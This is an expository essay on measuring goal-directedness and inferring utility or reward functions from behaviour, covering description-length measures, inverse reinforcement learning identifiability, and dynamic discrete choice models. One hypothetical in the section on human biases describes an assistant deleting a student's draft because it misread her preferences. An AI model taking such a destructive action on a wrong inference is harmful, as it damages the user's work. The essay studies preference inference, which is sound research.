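The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favour an agent by about 98,000 to 1. The balloon was hard to reach, and a device would be unlikely to get there even by an inefficient route. For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the odds are only about 940 to 1, because a simple device can also describe that path fairly well.

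For the random moves, the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. This means only that the device description is the better of the two. Both are poor explanations, because a plain copy of the 100 moves takes 200 bits, which is shorter than either.

For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch balloons with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without that allowance, the agent's description takes 132.9 bits instead of 43.7, and the device's description is 40 bits shorter than the agent's. So whether the triangle counts as an agent depends on whether the analyst's candidates include agents that can change goals.

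The wall-follower raises a similar problem. One might think that it wants to avoid walls, and Orseau and colleagues reply that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" accounts for its path without any purpose. That seems right, but their four candidate goals were all balloons, so the experiment never compared this rule with a goal of avoiding walls. (The probability they print for this path also implies a gap of about 25 bits rather than 37, though either is decisive.)

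The comparison also favours agents in that neither the map nor the planning adds bits to the agent's description. The computer uses a complete map to work out the best route to each balloon before it scores the path.

### Telos

The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* starts from the saying that humans are not utility maximisers but carry out adaptations that evolution gave them. Since one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what a person does, the author argues that the saying must be about which description of behaviour is shorter.

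The behaviour complexity of an agent is the length of the shortest program that turns its inputs and memories into actions. The alternative is to describe a utility function for which those actions are optimal, given expectations about the environment that come from Solomonoff's prior. But the function that always returns 0 is extremely short, and every policy is optimal for it. The author therefore adds the specification complexity, the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all the behaviours that the utility function permits. The measure is

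telos = (behaviour complexity + C) − (length of the utility function + specification complexity),

where C is the small fixed cost of converting a policy into a utility function that rewards following it.

For example, suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations with four possible actions in each. A table of its actions takes 2,000 bits, and suppose no shorter program produces them. If a 50-bit utility function narrows each choice to two equally good actions, specifying which one the agent takes requires another 1,000 bits. The description by goal then takes 1,050 bits, so the telos is 950 plus C. A utility function that always returns 0 would save nothing, because specifying the agent's actions would still take nearly all of the 2,000 bits.

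A reader of the essay objected that some agents have no utility function. The reader's example was an agent that always moves from state A to state B, from B to C, and from C back to A, which no ranking of the three states explains. The author replied that utility can depend on the whole history of inputs and actions, so a function can reward each of these moves. Such a function always exists, but it is no shorter than a plain rule for the same behaviour.

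The essay's examples are a pocket calculator, a person and an AI that maximises paperclip production. The calculator's only plausible goal is to give the right answer, and stating that goal takes as long as describing what the calculator does. The paperclip maximiser is supposed to have very complex behaviour, because it responds to every obstacle it meets, but a goal whose description is hardly longer than a program that recognises paperclips. People fall somewhere in between. The author measured none of these, and the claim about the paperclip maximiser has a mathematical difficulty.

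### How much shorter can a goal be?

Behaviour can look very complicated and still come from a short program, because Kolmogorov complexity counts only the program's length and ignores how long it runs. Suppose the choice rule is a planner that a computer can run, which takes a utility function U and a set of beliefs B about the environment and returns the best policy. Putting the planner in front of descriptions of U and B gives a program for the agent's behaviour. Therefore

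K(policy) ≤ K(U) + K(B) + c,

where c is roughly the length of the planner and doesn't depend on the goal. If several policies are equally good, the program also needs the bits that pick out the right one, but telos counts those already.

This rules out the example with 1,000 situations unless the planner and the beliefs are long. If together they take 300 bits, then adding the 50-bit utility function and the 1,000 bits of specification gives a 1,350-bit program that produces the agent's actions. The assumption that nothing shorter than the 2,000-bit table would produce them was therefore wrong. Orseau and colleagues recognise the same limit in their own method. Under Solomonoff's prior, the devices include an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description.

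A delivery robot works in a warehouse with a million squares. A table with a direction for each square takes two million bits, while naming the robot's destination takes 20. If neither description has to include a map of the warehouse, and a route planner takes 2,000 bits, the goal and planner together take 2,020 bits, about a thousandth of the table's length. But the program "plan a route to this square" is also a plain rule for the robot's behaviour. Compared with that rule, the goal saves at most the planner's 2,000 bits, and only if the planner isn't counted as part of the explanation. The score used earlier for the shopper does count it, in L(rule).

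Describing the robot by its goals is still useful in practice, because over a hundred trips the planner has to be described only once and each new destination adds 20 bits. Similarly, an economist with data on thousands of consumers can use one choice rule for all of them. The shortest direct program for the robot would presumably also contain a planner and a list of destinations. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of that program but doesn't show whether any part of it counts as a goal.

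Another problem with the Go example is that a perfect player's moves would often differ from the neural network's. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, though no computer could ever finish running it. On a board with 361 points, correcting each move that differed from the network's could take up to 8.5 bits. "It wants to win" may therefore help predict who will win, but it leaves much of the network's behaviour unexplained. Similarly, telos requires a utility function for which the behaviour is exactly optimal, so if a real paperclip maximiser sometimes chose a slightly worse way to make paperclips, the simple function would no longer qualify.

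In theory, the inequality does not apply to telos, because its planner is not a program. The agent's expectations come from Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. One of the most careful definitions of goal-directedness also relies on this uncomputability, though it may seem odd for the shorter description to depend on it.

### Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, found two ways to avoid the inequality. One is to count computation as well as program length. She adds to the length the logarithm of the time the program takes and the amount of memory it needs, each multiplied by a weight. She counts the time and memory used to prepare the program in the same way. As in Levin's measure, searching through every n-bit string then adds about as much to the total as writing out n bits.

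Counting running time makes a difference when a goal is easy to check but hard to achieve. Suppose an agent earns a reward for typing a number whose scrambled form, under some fixed scrambling routine, begins with 10,000 zeros. Describing the routine and the goal might take 3,000 bits. If the routine has no weakness to exploit, the agent must either store an answer, which takes about 10,000 bits, or try about 2^10,000 numbers, which also adds about 10,000 bits if the logarithm of running time has a weight of one and memory use is ignored. Its behaviour is therefore about 7,000 bits more complex than its goal. Under plain Kolmogorov complexity this gap would disappear, because "try every number until one works" is a short program. Counting time matters much less for the delivery robot. If its planner takes 100 million steps, the logarithm adds only 27 bits.

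Her other solution needs no prices. It assumes an agent whose beliefs are the uncomputable Solomonoff prior. Kosoy sets it out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), and Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write the definition as

g(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of [the smallest K(π′) − K(U, M)].

Here M is a universal machine that defines the agent's prior, and π′ ranges over all policies whose expected utility under U and that prior is at least π's. A policy scores high if some goal has a short description but only long programs could achieve it as well as the policy does.

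Under this definition, a program only has to do at least as well as the agent, not reproduce its behaviour. If the agent has complicated nervous tics that don't help it, reproducing them takes many bits, but they add nothing to g because a simpler policy without them does at least as well. Telos would need either a utility function that rewarded the tics or extra bits to specify them.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It predicts with the Solomonoff prior and takes the actions with the highest expected utility. No computable policy achieves as much expected utility as AIXI, so its g is infinite. But computable policies can score as high as we like. For any number k, only finitely many policies have programs shorter than k bits, and each falls short of AIXI by some amount. In Kosoy's framework, later moves matter less and less, so a long enough table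 of AIXI's first moves does better than all of these policies. A computer can follow the table because it is finite. Any policy that does as well needs at least k bits, while the utility function stays the same length.

For a computable policy, g can't exceed K(π) by more than a constant. Kosoy suggests thinking of g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A long table of random actions has a high K(π), but she conjectures that its g is low. Changing the universal machine used to measure description lengths changes g by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter's older measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, has no such guarantee.

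A reader objected that contrived reward functions would defeat the idea. For any deterministic policy, one can write a function that rewards the agent only as long as it has followed the policy exactly. This adds only a short wrapper to the policy's own description, so every policy would count as an optimiser. Kosoy answered that such a function is about as long as the policy, so it gives a score of around zero, and that a high score requires a function much shorter than the policy.

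The reader still asked how a policy could ever be much more complex than its reward function, since any trick that shortened the reward function would also shorten the policy once the wrapper was removed. Kosoy agreed that it couldn't be for contrived reward functions, which wrap the policy, but said that it could be for others. A function that rewards outcomes doesn't contain the policy, so somebody who has only the function must still work out what to do.

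Her answer is correct, but it depends on the two exceptions to the inequality. If planning were computable and running time carried no penalty, the inequality would apply to every reward function, and the reader would be correct up to the combined description length of the planner and the beliefs. Even when g is high, more than one utility function might account for it, and Kosoy has offered a conjecture on this question.

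### Measures a computer can calculate

Nobody can compute g, since it involves Kolmogorov complexity and a search over every utility function and universal machine. More recent measures are less general. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For each level of expected utility an agent could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. In a single decision, these policies follow the logit rule with different amounts of noise. MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's behaviour than a uniform guess does.

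In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and finds cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits per decision. If it always goes towards the cheese, MEG is 0.69, or exactly one bit. Doubling the utility of cheese makes no difference, because the best-fitting policy then has twice as much noise relative to utility. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the full bit.)

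MEG doesn't penalise long utility functions. In a description-length score, a utility function would save about 28 bits over 100 decisions by the 80 per cent mouse, so it would shorten the total description only if the function, the choice rule and its noise level took fewer than 28 bits to specify. MacDermott and colleagues instead exclude contrived functions by restricting what utility can depend on. For instance, they might let it depend on the mouse's position but not on its actions. If utility can depend on actions and the class of functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They conclude that scoring a language model using utility functions that depend on its own output text would reveal little.

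"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent earns 10 points in a goal area and loses 10 for falling off a cliff. As the goal area grew from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward function fell, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. But the score stayed high when a neural network was used to search for a utility function. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one did. This makes it hard to recover an agent's actual goal, because the agent has no reason to visit the other squares it values equally.

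Xu and Rivera compare two ways of generating a policy, which are picking its actions at random and picking a reward function at random, then taking a policy that is best for it. They divide the observed policy's probability under the second method by its probability under the first. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two code lengths. With ten states and four actions, a table of the action in each state takes 20 bits. If random reward functions lead to a particular policy with probability 2^−17, the ratio is 8 and the reward-based description saves 3 bits.

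To favour simple goals, they also use sparse reward functions, which reward only a few transitions between states. Sparsity is easy to calculate but only roughly related to description length. For example, a reward for entering every even-numbered state isn't sparse, yet its description is very short.

Xu and Rivera couldn't calculate these probabilities directly, so they trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. In small artificial environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. They also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on either every token in its training texts or only one or ten random ones, to mimic dense and sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the internal activations of some of these models correctly ranked others, fine-tuned on a different dataset, by sparsity. But tests with a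 simulated taxi were inconclusive. When the researchers altered 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifier rated the policy about as goal-directed as before.

Other work starts from a known goal and measures how hard the agent tries to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. The score is 0 if the model does no better than chance and 1 if it uses its capabilities fully. In one task, language models build towers from blocks whose heights they have to measure. A model that measures badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. An analyst who didn't account for the bad measurements might wrongly infer that the model prefers lower towers.

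*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that none of these measurements can be objective, because a score only reflects how well a formal model fits the system. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their own probability subjective. In their example of a triangle that changed direction, the agent explanation was 49 bits ahead under one set of hypotheses and 40 bits behind under another. But anyone who uses the same hypotheses and weights will get the same numbers, and can see which assumption reversed the result.

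Mistaken beliefs make the comparison harder still. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof by Bellot and co-authors that differences between an agent's model of the world and the real world strictly limit what can be inferred about its goals from its behaviour. An agent with a wrong map may walk away from the exit it is looking for and seem aimless when judged by the true map. The paper therefore also assesses behaviour relative to the agent's own beliefs. In a description-length score, the wrong map would be part of the explanation, worth including only if it saved more bits in describing the agent's route than it took to write down.

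## What choices leave undetermined when the choice rule is known

Even if an analyst knows that an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and has an unlimited record of its actions, several utility functions may fit every choice. Some of them predict different choices when a tax, an interest rate or the range of options changes. Minimum description length will usually select one of the functions that fit, even when the choices contain no evidence favouring it over the others.

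Much of the mathematics comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to another state and receives a reward. The environment determines how likely each action is to lead to each state. The agent maximises its total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

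### Units and zero points

Wei Dai's point that rescaling utility leaves behaviour unchanged also holds for rewards. Adding an amount c at every step raises the discounted total by c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this ambiguity as superficial and rescale every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). However, the constant has to be added at every step, including those after the agent leaves. If the agent receives nothing after leaving, an extra unit of reward for each step it stays gives it a reason to stay longer.

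A single agent's choices cannot fix the unit of utility, because even under the logit rule, more noise can offset larger utilities, as it did for the mouse and its cheese. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an analyst who assumes the wrong noise level gets the reward in the wrong units but still ranks all policies correctly. Minimising description length only picks a convention for the unit, selecting (1, 2, 3, 4) over the version with fractions if whole numbers are shorter in the reference language.

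Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can exclude a constant reward function either, but description length can, as in the example of 200 choices.

### Options the agent never took

A shopper who has never been offered good c may love it or hate it, and her choices between bundles of a and b will be the same either way. To find out, somebody has to offer her c. Until then, minimum description length predicts that she would pay nothing for c, because the shortest formula that fits her choices leaves it out.

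An option can also go untested because the agent always has something better to do. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, but another square, y, may have a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x runs through it. A second maze can show whether y is rewarding. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be rewarding. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent stays at whichever square it goes to, the reward at y is at least 0.8^7, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

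In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions a single environment allows. As Amin and Singh restate the result, a policy π is optimal for rewards R exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward in each state. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The expression (I − γP_π)^(−1) R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The condition is therefore that no action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the action the policy takes. These inequalities are linear in R, so a computer can solve them easily, but usually a whole region of reward functions satisfies them.

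To choose from this region, Ng and Russell proposed taking the reward function with the largest margin between the observed actions and the alternatives, after subtracting a penalty for the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours sparse functions, a rough substitute for functions with short descriptions. Amin and Singh tested the rule on a simulated agent in a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They generated 100 random mazes and tried ten penalty strengths in each. Even with the best combination, the estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5 on average. Although the true function was fairly simple, preferring simple functions didn't make up for seeing the agent in only one maze. Scoring each function by its description length in bits might have worked somewhat better, because the penalty depends on the total size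 of the rewards rather than on how long they take to describe.

### Rewards that cancel out

Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, an agent that enters a state with a potential of 10 receives an extra reward of 9 immediately and loses 10 at the next step. Losing 10 one step later is equivalent to losing 9 now, so the two changes cancel.

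The proof adds up the extra terms along any path s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on. After T steps they come to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. With finitely many states the potentials are bounded, so γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The total for every path from s_0 therefore falls by exactly Φ(s_0), and so does the expected total for every policy. The agent can't choose where it starts, so the best policies remain the best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit the result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Nothing in the proof depends on the environment, but it does require the same discount factor in the shaping term and in the agent's total.

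Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe another change to the reward function that leaves behaviour the same. An agent that maximises expected reward responds only to the average reward over an action's possible results. If a lottery ticket wins half the time, a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing leads to the same decisions as a reward of 5 either way, as long as the odds stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and this kind of redistribution are the only sources of ambiguity for agents that follow a logit rule with a known amount of noise. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less, because its choices don't show how much better that action was. Mistakes therefore give the analyst useful information if the agent makes them less often when they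 lose more reward.

Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can detect a shaping term, because a stretch may end before later moves cancel the extra reward. Skalse and colleagues show that if people make such comparisons with logit noise, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible move. Without such data, choosing the shortest description is again only a convention. "One point for reaching the exit" is shorter than the same reward with extra points for getting closer, but an animal that enjoys every step towards its food may behave identically to one that enjoys only the food.

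### Several environments and discount factors

Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise their reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for acting unpredictably. Such agents follow a logit rule applied to long-term values. If the reward f depends only on the state and the action, then for any policy π that sometimes takes every action, and any function v,

f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected value of v in the next state)

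is a reward function for which π is optimal and v(s) is the value of state s. The policy puts no limits on v. With ten states and four actions there are 40 unknown rewards, but the four probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. The ten missing ones are the values of the ten states.

Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor, or in a different environment, can supply the missing information. The two policies together give 40 equations for 20 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough that the equations are not redundant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into a condition that is easy to check and also necessary. It also describes cases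 in which data from several agents are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

An experimenter who can design the environments needs few of them. Amin and Singh first pair up the states and let the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. Each such environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. They find the worst state in the same way. Then, in every other state, they offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1 per cent, this procedure takes about 21 environments. Amin and Singh acknowledge that few experimenters can move their subjects between states at will. For mazes in which the experimenter can only build walls, they choose each new maze to rule out as many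 of the remaining reward functions as possible.

These results assume that the reward depends only on a single state (Amin and Singh) or on a state and an action (Cao and colleagues). If the reward can depend on both the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches, adding a shaping term leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, so testing the agent in more mazes will not reveal the term.

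A different discount factor will, and the consequences can be severe. An agent with γ = 0.85 values a repayment of 10 at only 8.5, so it gains 0.5 whenever it borrows 9. If the potentials are a thousand times larger, so is the gain, and the agent may do little except collect loans. Similarly, a ticket worth a million if it wins and minus a million if it loses averages zero at even odds, but 20,000 if the chance of winning rises to 51 per cent. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor or the environment, however small, some reward function that fits the original behaviour will be as wrong as their measure allows. (The only exception is an environment in which the agent's actions make no difference.)

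Those worst cases depend on enormous rewards that happen to cancel. Such rewards usually take extra bits to state, so description length gives a reason to discount them. It protects much less against a small potential that makes the reward function shorter.

### A firm's entry and exit

Economists have the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they estimate the payoffs of people and firms whose decisions affect their later options. Many of their models follow one that John Rust published in 1987. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) describes a standard version, in which random shocks affect the payoffs and the testable implications are the probabilities of each action in each state. These probabilities don't determine the payoffs, just as the 30 probabilities don't determine the 40 rewards. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*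 (2025) cites a 2002 proof of this by Magnac and Thesmar. The usual remedy is to set the payoff of one action to zero in every state.

Suppose a firm can enter a market for 20. Once inside, it can operate and earn 3 a year, or sell its equipment for 10 and leave. Its discount factor is 0.9, and there are no shocks. An economist who doesn't know these amounts sets the payoff from leaving to zero. This amounts to potential shaping with a potential of 10 inside the market and 0 outside it. The payoff from entering becomes −20 + 9 = −11, and the payoff from operating for a year becomes 3 + 9 − 10 = 2.

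| | True payoffs | Exit payoff set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 20 | 11 |
| Yearly profit | 3 | 2 |
| Payoff from leaving | 10 | 0 |
| Value of entering and staying | 7 | 7 |
| The same, with a new entry fee of 10 | −3 | −3 |
| The same, if entry costs rise by half | −3 | 1.5 |
| The same, if the discount factor falls to 0.85 | −3 | 0.3 |

The economist correctly predicts that a fee of 10 would keep the firm out. If entry costs rise by half, the true cost also rises by 10 and the firm stays out, but the economist adds half of 11 and predicts that the firm will enter. The prediction is also wrong if higher interest rates reduce the discount factor to 0.85.

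Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that some predictions are determined even when the payoffs aren't. They give examples of predictions that are determined and predictions that aren't, for a firm's entry and exit and for farmers' use of land. If a known sum is added to a payoff, as with the fee, a single decision-maker's response is determined. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the response may not be determined when firms compete, because a subsidy to one firm changes how often its rival faces competition, and so changes the rival's environment.

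Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, extends this point to other models by grouping together all the versions of a model that differ only by changes its assumptions allow. A quantity can be determined only if it is the same in every version. Percentage changes often fail this test because they depend on where zero is. In Gao's example, a day warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000 per cent in Celsius but 3.6 per cent in Kelvin. The increase of one half in the firm's entry costs is ambiguous for the same reason.

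The missing payoff may be observable. If the economist learns that the equipment sells for 10, all three payoffs follow. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* mentions a 2014 study of bulk shipping by Kalouptsidi that used additional data to address the problem. A rough figure for the resale price may also be enough. If the price is S, the value of entering after entry costs rise by half is 1.5 − 0.45S, so the firm stays out at any price above 3.33. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They look for the range of outcomes consistent with the choices, since only a narrow set of predictions has a single answer.

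The discount factor was known in this example, but economists often have to estimate it. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* reports a result by Berry and Tamer for a monopolist that can never return once it leaves the market. If the payoff in one state is known, the monopolist's choices determine its discount factor. Under other restrictions, several discount factors may fit its choices.

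Minimizing description length doesn't solve the problem in the firm example, and may make it harder to notice. In most codes the payoffs −11, 2 and 0 take fewer bits to write than −20, 3 and 10, so the method would select the economist's convention along with its mistaken predictions. Another version, with a potential of 30, gives the firm 7 for entering, 0 for operating and −20 for leaving. It is about as short and fits the choices equally well, but describes a very different business.

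### Beliefs and stakes

The discussion so far assumes that the analyst knows the agent's beliefs. If the beliefs are unknown too, an agent that thinks an event is unlikely but very harmful may act just like one that thinks it is more likely but less harmful.

Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a nuisance of size c, and being without it in the rain costs her a loss of L. She takes it if

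(odds of rain) × L > c.

If she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and L is 2, she takes any umbrella whose nuisance is below 2. If she puts the odds of rain at 1 to 3 and L is 6, she makes the same choices, because 6 × ⅓ is also 2.

Expected utility multiplies the utility in each state of the world by the probability of that state, and her choices depend only on the products. Different probabilities therefore fit the same choices if the utilities change to compensate. If utility may depend on the state, which economists call state-dependent utility, any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1 fits her choices. The two accounts still make different predictions. If she came to believe that the chance of rain was one half, she would take umbrellas with a nuisance of up to 2 on the first account and up to 6 on the second.

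Her responses to weather forecasts don't separate the accounts if she updates correctly on forecasts of known reliability. A forecast that is three times as common before wet days as before dry ones triples her odds of rain, and she will then accept a nuisance of up to 6 on either account. An experiment with known chances would work better. If a coin toss decides whether a sprinkler soaks her path, and she minds sprinklers as much as rain, the largest nuisance she accepts equals her loss.

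Bets can reveal her beliefs too. Suppose a small bet pays 2 if it rains and costs 1 if it doesn't. She would accept it if she thought the odds of rain were even, but refuse it if she thought they were 1 to 3. This inference assumes that money is worth as much to her on wet days as on dry ones. The theorem by Chambers and colleagues on recovering beliefs from choices between payments makes the same assumption for subjective expected utility, which applies one utility function for money to every state.

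Many analysts assume that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which is reasonable for somebody who has watched the weather for years. If the assumption is wrong, it introduces an error into the inferred utility function. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard choice rules, an analyst who is mistaken about the agent's beliefs about the environment may infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies.

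A short code need not match her beliefs. In the eight-symbol language used earlier, even odds and a loss of 2 take three symbols: 1, 1 and 2. Odds of 1 to 3 and a loss of 6 take nine, because 3 has to be written as + 1 2 and 6 as × 2 + 1 2. At 3 bits a symbol, the difference is 18 bits, or prior odds of about 262,000 to 1 in favour of the first account. If she actually puts the odds at 1 to 3, the shorter code assigns her the wrong belief, and no number of umbrella choices will correct it.

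Even a record of her bets might not be enough. The code could keep the even odds and fit the bets by making money worth three times as much to her on dry days as on wet ones. Writing that ratio as `1` and `+ 1 2` takes four more symbols, for a total of seven, still two fewer than the true account.

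## What choices leave undetermined when the choice rule is unknown

The woman with the umbrella may be wrong about the weather, but she always acts sensibly on what she believes. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so an analyst has to infer their choice rule along with their utility function. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An analyst who assumes instead that she overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

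### Any utility function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann study this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call a choice rule p and a utility function R compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the analyst knows the person's complete policy and everything about the environment. The analyst can therefore predict everything the person will do, so observing more behaviour would add nothing.

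Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every utility function, some choice rule produces that policy from that utility function. The one-line proof takes p to be the rule that returns π whatever utility function it receives. For example, the rule "start a month early, then work through the last few nights" produces the student's behaviour whether she loves sleep or hates it.

Somebody who wants to act on her behalf is then in a difficult position. Suppose an assistant has to bring her tea or coffee, and each drink has a utility for her between −1 and 1. If the assistant always brings tea, she may value tea at −1 and coffee at 1, and so lose 2 compared with the best choice. This loss is called regret. Flipping a coin reduces her expected regret to 1 in the worst case, and no other method does better. Everitt and co-authors proved the general version for a related problem:

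max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

where π is now the assistant's policy. To see why, take the utility function under which the greatest possible regret occurs, along with its negative. The assistant's regret under the first is the gap between the best achievable total and its own, and its regret under the second is the gap between its own total and the worst. These two gaps add up to the greatest possible regret, so one of them must be at least half of it.

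The bound concerns the worst case, and a utility function under which the assistant's policy is a disaster may be very improbable. But the analyst can't conclude that it is improbable without a prior over choice rules, because the probability of the behaviour given a utility function depends on how probable each rule is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be without a further assumption.

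### Degenerate pairs

A prior over choice rules based on description length does not always penalise a rule that merely contains the policy. Such a rule can contain the shortest program for the behaviour, which makes it as well compressed as any other explanation. The prior penalised the table of ones and zeros because the table copied the shopper's choices one at a time.

Suppose the shopper always takes the bundle with the higher a + 2b. Three other pairs produce the same behaviour.

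| Pair | Utility function | Choice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Take the bundle with the higher a + 2b, whatever the utility function |
| Greedy | 1 for taking the bundle with the higher a + 2b, 0 for taking the other | Take the action with the highest immediate utility |
| Negated greedy | −1 for taking the bundle with the higher a + 2b, 0 for taking the other | Take the action with the lowest immediate utility |

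These pairs are degenerate because one half of each contains a copy of the policy and the other half is trivial. Unlike the table of ones and zeros, they perfectly predict her choices between new bundles, but they don't provide a believable description of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate pairs are always among the shortest if the reference language is c-reasonable. A language is c-reasonable if none of four ways of converting one pair into another adds more than c bits to the length of a pair's shortest description. In the first three conversions, we run the starting pair's rule on its utility function to obtain the policy, then build a different one of the three degenerate pairs from it. The fourth negates both the rule and the utility function.

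If the shortest pair compatible with a person's policy is K bits long, converting it gives each of the three degenerate pairs in at most K + c bits. The degenerate pairs are also compatible with the policy, so none can be shorter than K bits, and all three are within c bits of the minimum.

In ordinary programming languages, c should be small, since the conversions take only a few lines of code. Finding the highest utility, for instance, needs a loop and a comparison. But a language could give the correct pair a one-symbol name and every other pair an extremely long description. In that language, c would be enormous and the result would be worthless. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann rely on intuition to judge whether c is small enough.

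I would add that a small difference in length can still be a large difference in probability.

A difference of fifty bits is negligible next to the length of a description of everything a person would ever do, but it gives prior odds of about 10^15 to 1. The theorem therefore allows a description-length prior to favour one of these pairs overwhelmingly. However, a few lines of syntax can produce a gap of that size, and another reasonable description language may reverse it.

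Counting running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. The indifferent rule doesn't use the utility function, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy rule seems more likely to be excluded, because it computes the utility of every action, and each computation runs the whole policy. With 1,000 actions, this adds about 10 bits under Levin's measure, which counts the logarithm of the running time. It would add far more under a measure that counts the running time itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid this extra running time. If the rule can read the utility function's source code, it can detect that the function is only a wrapper around a policy and run that policy once.

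### A pair and its negative

The negative of a choice rule p, written −p, gives the same policy for a utility function R that p gives for −R. Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(−(−R)), which is p(R), the original policy. In a c-reasonable language, negating both the choice rule and the utility function changes the length of the pair by at most c bits. So for every compatible pair, including the correct one, there is another compatible pair of similar length with the opposite utility function.

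In the example of 200 choices, minimising −(a + 2b) took 3 bits more than maximising a + 2b, which favoured the natural reading. The same 3-bit difference can also favour the wrong reading. Suppose a commuter always takes the quickest route, and the language has a symbol t for travel time. With 3 bits per symbol and one bit for the rule, "t, minimised" takes 4 bits and "−t, maximised" takes 7. In the shorter description, utility rises with travel time, so the commuter prefers long journeys but always chooses the route she likes least. This description is shorter only because the language has a symbol for travel time, which she avoids, and needs another symbol to negate it.

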